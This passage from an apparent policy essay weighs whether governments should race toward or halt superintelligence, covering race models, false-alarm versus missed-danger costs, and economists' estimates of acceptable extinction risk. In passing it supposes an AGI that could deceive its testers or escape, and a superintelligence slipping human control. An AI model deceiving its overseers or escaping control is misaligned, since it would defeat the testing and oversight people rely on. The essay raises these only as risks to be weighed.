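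Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn how skilled they both are. A weak team that knows it is weak drops more precautions, and a strong team does the same if it sees a close competitor. But teams in this model move only once, so they can't use information to respond to a rival's recklessness. In practice, an inspector's report that a rival hasn't sped up helps prevent a race, though a report that the rival is only a month behind may start one. Ideally, an agreement would reveal whether a rival has sped up without revealing how close it is.

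Faster detection can discourage companies from stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study companies that can't restart once they have stopped. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster, because a company that stops first falls behind before its rival finds out. If detection is fast, each company would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can therefore tempt companies to wait for each other, until it becomes fast enough to make stopping first safe. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a date to stop together.

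### More players, leaders and gradual cheating

Most of these models have only two players. With more players, each country has to trust all the others at once. If each of eight rivals has an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all eight keep it is only 43%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. This is a reason for governments to start with America and China, which could then put pressure on everyone else.

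The models also treat each country as one person, but its leaders may not want what its citizens want. A president faces an election within four years, and a leader who expects to command a superintelligence may value winning more than the public does. If, for citizens, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, their switch point is 10%. If their leader values winning twice as much but considers doom equally bad, the leader's switch point is 18%. At a risk of 15%, the citizens are then in a stag hunt while the leader is still in a prisoner's dilemma. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has a further reason to hurry.

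States usually cheat gradually rather than choosing outright between building and pausing. A country could keep its promise not to build superintelligence but prepare everything it would need to finish quickly. If both countries did this, the agreement would formally remain in force, but there would be less time to respond to a breach. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, in which a state continues development more carefully, and expect it to be rational only in a narrow range of cases.

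### How one sceptical rival can undo a pause

The most serious omission in most of these models is disagreement between the two sides about the danger. Suppose that America puts the risk at 20%, China puts it at 5%, and both consider extinction nine times as bad as winning is good. By its own estimate, China gains 0.5 by building alone and nothing by pausing, so it builds. America then expects −1.8 if it races and −2.6 if it doesn't, so it races too. A joint pause would have held if China had shared America's estimate of the risk.

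By its own estimates, China also loses from a race, expecting −0.45 compared with 0 from a joint pause. A sceptical government may therefore support a pause it can't escape, even if it wouldn't keep to one voluntarily. Suppose inspectors might catch China cheating early enough for America to race on equal terms. China should then comply if it thinks the chance of being caught in time is above about 53%. If it put the extinction risk at 1%, that chance would need to be 91%. If it saw no risk, no inspection could make cheating worse than complying without a further penalty or reward.

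A state's suspicion that its rival is sceptical of the risk can be enough to cause a race. Suppose that China agrees with America that the risk is 20%, but America thinks there is a 60% chance that China is a sceptic who will build regardless. That leaves at most a 40% chance that China will pause. America needs that chance to be 44% before it will pause itself, so it builds. China would have paused, but if it expects America to build, it will build too.

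*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result for two companies that would each like to stop if the other did, but fear that their rival will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the companies may stop at once or race to the end. If trust is high enough, they are very unlikely to race forever. Governments that fear extinction therefore have a reason to publish their evidence and let rivals' scientists examine it, since a rival needs to know both that the danger is real and that the other side believes it is.

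## What does it cost to act on the wrong assumption?

If one government believes that racing to superintelligence would kill everyone and another believes that it wouldn't, one of them is wrong. Both may have to choose a policy before they find out which. The simplest way to compare their possible mistakes is to allow only two facts and two policies:

| Policy | The fast route is deadly | The fast route is safe |
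|---|---|---|
| Race | Missed danger: everyone dies | No mistake: the benefits come early |
| Halt | No mistake, provided the halt holds | False alarm: people wait for the benefits or lose them |

A government can miss a danger by treating a deadly development route as safe, or raise a false alarm by restricting a safe one. Without better evidence, it can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. If it halts development at the first sign of danger, it will more often halt unnecessarily, and if it waits for proof, it will more often act too late.

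Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described AI leaders' dilemma as "slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control". Most people imagine losing control as the result of missing a real danger, but falling behind is only one of the harms of slowing down over a false alarm.

### Missed danger

Governments usually learn how dangerous a technology is from its accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the fault and airlines fix it. After human extinction, no one would be left to learn from the mistake. A smaller accident might give warning first, but a government that races to build superintelligence is betting that the warning will come in time and that its rivals will heed it too. If people survived but permanently lost control of the AI, they could not undo the mistake either.

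If superintelligence caused human extinction, most of the people killed would have had no say in its development. About four in five would be citizens of countries other than America and China, where most frontier development happens. A country racing to build superintelligence would keep much of the benefit if it succeeded, but everyone would die if it failed, so it has reason to accept more risk than it would if it also counted other countries' losses.

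In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith discusses people who admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but who oppose any slowdown. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, says that in the scenarios where humanity needs a slowdown, their plan is to die. This is a fair challenge to anyone who rules out restraint altogether. It is less troubling for someone who thinks that a halt would fail in those scenarios anyway or would cause a different disaster.

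### False alarm

The victims of a false alarm would be hard to identify, because they would be people whom an unbuilt technology would have helped. Carlsmith puts annual deaths at about 60 million, or 0.75% of everyone alive, which can serve as a ceiling on the yearly medical loss. Even a benevolent superintelligence wouldn't prevent all of those deaths, least of all in its first year. But if it prevented only one in a hundred, each year of needless delay would lead to 600,000 avoidable deaths, and a ten-year halt would lead to six million.

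The economic loss would also build up over time. If superintelligence raised the world's growth rate from 3% to 4%, a ten-year halt would leave the world economy about 9% smaller at the end than without one. Many people expect a much larger effect on growth, which would make the loss proportionally larger.

How much of this we would lose in a halt depends on what the halt allowed. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied to a US senator who had asked AI companies to pause. Londoño's best example is a set of viruses that a Stanford team made with the help of AI. The viruses quickly killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, so they might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. He says a pause would stop such work, which is true of a pause on all AI development.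 But Plan S, the draft treaty for a halt, would let people keep using existing models and build narrow ones for biology and medicine, so they would lose only what narrow AI could not do.

#### A lead lost to a rival that did not stop

A false alarm would be much worse for a country that halted alone. Anthropic argues that the countries that lead in AI will shape the rules and norms that govern it, and that those countries should be democracies. If the United States halted for a year or two, it would probably lose its lead, which the analyst Kyle Chan put at several months or more in written testimony to a US House committee.

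Slowing down may have smaller downsides than this suggests. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. America could therefore slow its research to China's pace and use the spare chips to run more AI. If the two countries' models were equally good, America could still run several defending AIs for every Chinese AI attacking it.

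This argument supports pacing rather than a halt. Having nine times as many AI workers as a rival is a great advantage while both sides' workers are equally capable. But after a halt of a few years, a rival that had kept going might have far more capable workers, even if it had fewer of them. Most advocates of a halt therefore want one that also binds China, which makes losing the advantage less likely but adds the burden of enforcing it.

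#### Protected companies and neglected problems

A company that already has a leading model would benefit from a law that stopped anyone else from building one. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, objected that small firms and open-source developers would struggle to get licences to train advanced AI. ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) reported the same worry when the leading companies were themselves calling for caution.

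O'Shaughnessy also thought fear of superintelligence was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. When OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he proposed licences for powerful future systems and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy's doubts about how far AI would progress now look mistaken, but these objections don't depend on them. A government has limited time and political support, and whatever it uses on a danger that turns out not to exist can't go toward others.

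### The price of extraordinary powers

A halt would also give governments new powers over what people may build and publish. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, consider the cost of such powers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had suggested that AI is abnormal enough for the government to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In the essay, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it:

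- restricts an activity because of harms that people predict, rather than harms that have happened
- restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that a terrorist might use
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of these things requires a stronger justification, not that governments should never do them. A halt would be precautionary, and it would bypass normal lawmaking if a president ordered it. Whether it would restrict the wrong people depends on the type of danger. The essay is about misuse, where a criminal does the harm and the company only makes the tool. If a company loses control of a superintelligence, the company is responsible, and restricting the company is much more like ordinary safety regulation.

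Their example of a restriction that governments came to regret is encryption. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, so it limited exports of encryption software, proposed that every encryption product include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption later made online shopping and banking possible. Officials in the 1990s could easily imagine criminals using encryption, but hardly anyone foresaw the industries that the controls were holding back.

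Nuclear nonproliferation is a different kind of example because the danger was real, and it shows how burdensome even a justified restriction can be. Keeping the bomb from spreading has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. They see no such bottleneck for AI, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by a few months at most. They expect that a government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to companies' own models, and perhaps eventually researchers' travel. The next powerful digital technology would prompt calls for the same restrictions, so the government's powers might never lapse.

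Supporters of a halt reply that advanced chips are such a bottleneck. Both sides are partly right, because they want to prevent different things. Inspectors could probably find the chips needed to build the first superintelligence, but not the far smaller number that would soon be enough to match last year's AI systems. A halt aimed only at frontier systems would therefore need less intrusive powers than nonproliferation in general, at least until better methods made it possible to build superintelligence with few chips too.

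Some supporters of restraint have studied the legal obstacles to it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government would be stopping speech before it is published. American courts seldom allow that. Scher is also the lead author of Plan S, which would ban some research.

Lastly, the essay argues that restrictions crowd out resilience. Preparing hospitals, power grids and schools for AI-assisted attacks requires funding from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies alone. A government may therefore restrict companies and neglect preparation. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction would fail and society would have no second defence. Londoño adds that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders,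 who now get the best models first. But defenders have some advantages even with equal tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that making these programs freely available helped defenders most, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. A pause could also help defenders if governments used the time to prepare.

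### Past mistakes of both kinds

Leaded petrol shows how long governments can ignore a danger. People already knew that lead was poisonous when General Motors began selling the fuel in the 1920s, and one expert called the additive a "malicious and creeping" poison. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* describes how General Motors and Standard Oil dismissed the warnings. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, ran out of it in July 2021. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports a United Nations estimate that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and save $2.4 trillion.

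*Late lessons from early warnings*, a report from the European Environment Agency, suggests why this kind of mistake is common. Preventing harm has definite costs, which particular companies have to pay soon. The harm from doing nothing is less definite, comes later and falls on people who may never learn what made them ill. AI fits this pattern only partly, because halting it could also harm people without anyone knowing who they were. The companies would certainly notice a halt, but patients who died waiting for a cure that superintelligence would have found would be as hard to identify as the people whom lead poisoned.

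Japan's nuclear shutdown is a well-documented case of a restriction that probably did more harm than it prevented. Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. Replacing it with imported fossil fuels cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of GDP, and household electricity prices in the Tokyo region rose by 38%. People responded by using less heating. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions where prices rose by different amounts and found that cold weather killed more people where prices had risen more. They estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population.

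The deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths it prevented by averting other accidents. The paper instead compares them with the deaths from the Fukushima accident itself, which shutting down the other reactors could not undo. About 1,230 people died as a result of the evacuation, and a projection put eventual deaths from radiation at 130. If the shutdown raised deaths in the rest of Japan at the same rate as in the 21 cities, it killed about 4,600 people in four years. To save that many lives, it would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima. That seems very unlikely, although preventing one far worse accident near a large city would have saved as many.

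Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, argue that people worry too much about false alarms. They collected 88 examples that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. In about a third of them the risk was real, in another third scientists had not settled the question, and in others no government had regulated anything. Only four were false alarms. One of these began in 1976, when 12 American soldiers caught a new swine flu and one of them died. The government set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country against an epidemic that never came. It vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result.

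Four out of 88 is the share of critics' complaints that held up. To find the share of precautions that proved needless, Hansen and Tickner would also have had to count the precautions that nobody complained about. They also don't count a restriction as a false alarm if the original risk was real, even if the restriction did more harm than the risk. Japan's reactor shutdown would not count as a false alarm, since reactors can melt down. Their study is good evidence that industries dismiss risks as false alarms too readily, but it doesn't show that over-restriction is rare.

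The harm from all these mistakes, even leaded petrol, was limited, and people could still act to correct them. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015, the US government gave up most of its controls on encryption, and governments banned leaded petrol. We can learn from a century of such cases which error governments tend to make, but not how to weigh an error that nobody could correct.

### The break-even probability

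A calculation shows how likely the danger must be for a halt to be the better choice. Let p be the probability that the fast route is deadly, M the loss from a missed danger, F the loss from a false alarm, and h the chance that a halt works. The loss is zero for taking the fast route when it is safe, or for halting successfully when it is deadly.

If governments race, they lose M with probability p, so their expected loss is pM. If they halt, they lose F if the route was safe, which has probability 1 − p. If the route was deadly, they still lose M whenever the halt fails. Their expected loss is therefore (1 − p)F + p(1 − h)M. The two policies are equally good when:

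pM = (1 − p)F + p(1 − h)M

Subtracting p(1 − h)M from both sides leaves phM = (1 − p)F. Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = F / (F + hM)

A halt has a smaller expected loss than racing only if the probability that the route is deadly is above p*. Suppose F is 10 and M is 200, so a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Then p* is 10/210, or 4.8%, if the halt is certain to work, and 10/60, or 16.7%, if it has a one-in-four chance of working. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the route is deadly should support the first halt and oppose the second.

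By this formula, Scher and colleagues are right that a 10% risk justifies a halt if a missed danger is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm and the halt is certain to work. If the halt has a one-in-four chance of working, a missed danger has to be at least 36 times as bad. Most people would probably say that everyone dying is at least that much worse than a long delay, but they might hesitate if the false alarm involved a war.

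#### How well a halt might work

Nobody has good evidence about h. A halt might fail because negotiators never reach an agreement, because a country cheats, or because researchers waste the time it gives them. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

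A halt can also remove only part of the danger, in which case h is the share removed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a model of how AI companies might divide their computing power, assumes that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That would remove 47% of the danger, and with F at 10 and M at 200, p* would be 9.7%. If the probability starts at 25%, the same pause reduces it to 10.1%, removing 60% of the danger. These figures depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is, so they aren't evidence that a pause would work, but they show why someone who thinks the danger is very large should use a lower h.

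#### What the formula leaves out

Whether or not the danger is real, a halt would require inspectors to intrude on people's privacy, and countries might fight over enforcement. If a halt caused the whole loss F even when the route was deadly, the break-even probability would be F/(hM), which is 5% for a halt that is certain to work and 20% for one with a one-in-four chance. The actual loss when the route is deadly is probably between zero and F, because nobody loses the benefits of a superintelligence that would have killed them.

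Racing has costs even on a safe route. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if other countries saw American AI as a serious enough threat, they might take extreme preventive action, whether or not the AI could shift the balance of power. F should therefore be the cost of a halt minus the costs of the race it replaces. If the race would cost 4, F falls from 10 to 6, and the break-even probabilities fall to 2.9% and 10.7%.

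The table also assumes that a deadly route is certain to kill everyone. If it would instead kill everyone one time in five, the expected loss from missing the danger is 40 rather than 200. With a certain halt, p* is then 20%. The total risk of extinction at that point is 20% of 20%, or 4%, which is close to the original 4.8%. People who use the formula need to say whether they mean the probability that the route is deadly or the total probability of extinction.

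Both F and h depend on how long the halt lasts, since a longer halt causes a larger loss but gives researchers more time. The table leaves out pacing and treats the decision as final, although a government could start with a short halt and reconsider. It also assumes that governments should choose the option with the smallest expected loss, a rule some decision theorists reject when nobody knows the probabilities.

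### Does the asymmetry always favour caution?

Many supporters of caution argue that extinction is so much worse than delay that any real chance of it justifies a halt. The formula seems to support this argument, because p* approaches zero as M grows. For a 1% risk to justify a halt, M must be 99 times F if the halt is certain to work, and 396 times F if it has a one-in-four chance of working. Anyone who counts the lives of future generations could easily accept either ratio. Carlsmith counts them and supports restraint, but he objects to advocates who talk as though a risk of 1% or less were enough to justify a halt, however fast safety research is progressing.

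One objection is that the halt might be very likely to fail. With F at 10 and M at 200, a halt that has a 5% chance of working is worthwhile only if the route is at least 50% likely to be deadly. The halt could also make a deadly outcome more likely, if careful countries stopped and careless ones didn't. Then h would be negative, and no level of danger would justify the halt. Carlsmith thinks a badly designed halt could also cause a backlash that made later restraint harder.

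A very large M can make up for a small h, as long as h is positive, but not for the chance, t, that a halt itself causes a disaster as bad and as permanent as extinction. If such disasters are so bad that nothing else matters, governments should choose the policy that makes one less likely. A halt prevents one with probability ph and causes one with probability t, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than about t/h. If t is 2% and h is 25%, p must be greater than about 8%. Making extinction a thousand times worse doesn't lower that threshold, because it makes the disaster that a halt might cause a thousand times worse too.

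The argument from asymmetry therefore depends on whether acting on a false alarm could do irreversible harm, such as lasting tyranny. Carlsmith worries most that an international halt would concentrate power over AI in a few hands or give authoritarian states an advantage. Enforcing a halt could also start a war between great powers. Racing could lead to tyranny or war too, so t should include only the danger that a halt adds, and people disagree about whether it adds any.

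#### A halt that never ends

A halt could also become permanent simply because nobody restarts development. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues that AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would scare them away. Progress would then depend on slow improvements in chips. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

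American nuclear power shows that an industry can stop for a very long time. Hansen and Tickner point out that reactor orders began to fall sharply several years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Opponents of regulation often blame the public's fear after the accident, but the earlier decline supports wolajacy's emphasis on money. But other countries kept building reactors, and America kept the knowledge of how to build them. After a worldwide halt on AI, each new generation could still decide to start again, which would be impossible after human extinction. So a permanent halt should be included in t only with a discount, even by someone who thinks that humanity needs superintelligence.

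It may also be hard to discover that a halt was a mistake. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, describes the work of the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that some harms from AI show up only in real use, so slowing down deprives people of evidence. He makes an exception for AI that couldn't be withdrawn afterwards, where people should look for ways to learn in the laboratory. Superintelligence is the clearest case for that exception. A government that had halted its development would then have to judge from laboratory tests whether it was safe to continue, and people who feared extinction might never accept the results.

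#### Other dangers during the wait

A superintelligence that people could control might protect them from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to civilisation. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year as a rough figure for the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. At that rate, the risk over a 30-year halt is about 3%. The halt itself would add less than that, because even a safe superintelligence would take time to remove these threats and might create new ones. A halt of two or three years would add a tiny risk compared with the dangers from AI that most supporters of a halt have in mind.

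The yearly risk might not stay at 0.1%. AI that falls well short of superintelligence could help more people make biological weapons, and defences might not keep up. If a pause began after such systems had spread, people would remain exposed to them for as long as it lasted. Carlsmith takes this as a reason for governments to pause earlier, if they pause at all.

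## How large must the risk be before delay is the better choice?

To use the break-even formula, a government needs to know how much worse extinction is than delay. Several economists and philosophers have tried to work this out by imagining a single planner who acts for everyone and has no rivals. The planner can build a superintelligence that will bring enormous benefits if it doesn't kill everyone, and must decide how large a chance of extinction to accept. The researchers' answers range from 97% to about 0.001%, mostly because they disagree about what the planner should value.

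### Trading survival for wealth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times as fast as American living standards have grown over the past 150 years. Each year that people run it, there is also a 1% chance that it kills everyone. The planner can switch it off at any time and keep the wealth gained so far. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as:

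g ≥ δ × v

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, another year of AI adds 10% of consumption, against an expected loss equivalent to 1% × 6, or 6%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12%, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

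As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. With a yearly risk of 1%, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ):

- With γ at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The planner should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.
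- With γ at 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.
- With γ at 3, the planner should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

The results differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives someone who consumes c a welfare of 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 for the average American today and death counts as zero. The average American's welfare is therefore 6, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. A planner who could make everyone infinitely rich overnight should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

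By the same formula, richer people should accept less risk than poorer people. In return for 10% growth, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 0.8%.

### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first switch the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, people get richer faster and may also live to 200. Jones calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that the planner should accept:

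| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because a second century of life can be as good as the first, whereas extra wealth adds little to the lives of people who are already rich. Halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer.

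A planner who cares more about the distant future will accept less risk if AI only makes people richer, but more if AI also doubles lifespans. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If lifespans also double, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this rise comes from assuming that birth rates stay the same, so that the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting of the future, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of 50%.

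All these figures assume that the planner must take the AI now or never have it. A planner who cared about future generations and could wait for a safer version would have a strong reason to wait, since those generations would still get their long lives. Jones acknowledges that he has left out safety research and that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *The A.I. Dilemma* to include safety progress and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, finds that a pause is best in some cases.

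The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse. If they are right, all the figures in the table are too high.

Reducing the risk may be better than either accepting the AI or refusing it. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense even without counting the benefit to future generations.

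### A similar model with far lower limits

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. With γ at 1, the planner should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 45%. With γ at 1.5, the value they prefer, the limit is 0.28%. With γ at 2, it is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%, even though he assumes slower growth from AI.

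The two models differ mainly in how high welfare already is. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero when people consume the bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that. At that level, welfare is so close to its ceiling that more wealth can hardly improve it. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the average American consumes only seven times as much as someone whose life is barely worth living.

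Both assumptions are hard to believe. If the minimum were 47,000 times lower than American consumption, people could get by on less than a dollar a year. If it were seven times lower, it would be about $5,700 a year, and billions of people live on less than that without thinking they would be better off dead. The exact limits are therefore unreliable. Still, in both models, extra wealth alone justifies a risk of at most a few per cent if γ is well above 1, as most studies of individual behaviour suggest.

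Those studies are about money, though, and Growiec and Prettner warn that people's attitudes to extinction may be quite different. They also point out that the decision may fall to a few company leaders who are unusually willing to take risks. In their model, even a planner with γ at 1 should be willing to give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

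### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of wealth. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which adds up over months. Surgery could kill the patient immediately or add many healthy years. Everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously, so refusing to build superintelligence is not safe for them either.

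The average living person can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence could cure ageing and lower everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching a superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

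Building superintelligence gives people a longer life expectancy than never building it as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If superintelligence would have been safe and is never built, each person loses 1,360 years of life, which is 34 times the 40 years each would lose to extinction. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

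#### Launching now or later

The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers a planner who can wait while safety research reduces the risk. His formula for the best launch date implies that waiting is better whenever the risk is above:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, which is 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. About 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, so the planner should wait only while research reduces the risk enough to make up for those deaths.

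| Yearly fall in the risk | Waiting is better above | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When waiting is an option, even someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions should delay a superintelligence that has a 20% chance of killing everyone, if a year of research would cut that chance by a tenth or more. The best delay is longest when research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, the system is soon safe, and if it is very slow, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls.

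Discounting the future usually favours a longer wait, because it makes centuries of extra life count for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44%. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because it makes the better life worth more the sooner it starts.

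#### Moving fast, then pausing

The pace of safety research will probably vary. Bostrom expects moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how the results will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he then expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and a slowdown as they run out of easier problems.

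On these assumptions, a month of delay reduces the risk most just after AGI arrives. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning quick progress to AGI and then slow progress to full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the planner should pause once AGI arrives, for a few months to a few years, before deploying the system widely. In some, the planner should even hurry beforehand to reach that point sooner.

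He gives two further reasons not to pause early. People might decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance suddenly when the pause ended, leaving less time to learn from weaker systems.

In another of Bostrom's models, the planner does best to launch early if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix the length of the pause in advance. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures would identify the most dangerous systems.

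The case for hurrying depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which is Bostrom's guess. It also requires that people control the system when the pause begins. If an AGI could already deceive its testers or escape, the most productive time for safety research would also be the most dangerous, and the planner would have done better to slow down earlier.

### Objections to the surgery argument

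In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive now. Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to anyone born later, or to living people's wish for humanity to continue after them. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves other moral views for later work. Häggström doesn't think that is enough, because policymakers may take the conclusion literally and ignore the qualification.

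Bostrom has replied that he regards this view as one part of a fuller judgement, not as the correct view. He adds that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but spending less on future people is very different from not caring whether there will be any. He also argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want caution for their grandchildren's sake while younger people want speed for their parents' sake. This argument works only for living relatives, not for descendants who haven't been born yet.

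The argument also assumes an extraordinary advance in medicine. A superintelligence might find no cure for ageing, or take decades to find one and distribute it to everybody. Ordinary medicine might also make great progress without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom accepts this last point. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. His model also treats death as the worst possible result, so it leaves out futures in which people survive but live in permanent servitude.

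Häggström's most serious objection is about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but whoever launches a superintelligence puts eight billion people at risk, including those who have refused. He thinks the launch should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, which a survey could test.

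Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. His paper doesn't discuss consent, but it gives a reason why consent would be hard to get. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch is more likely to be in their interest than in that of someone young, healthy and comfortable. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would therefore justify an earlier date. But that would mean risking young people's lives, without asking them, to benefit others.

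### Counting people who don't exist yet

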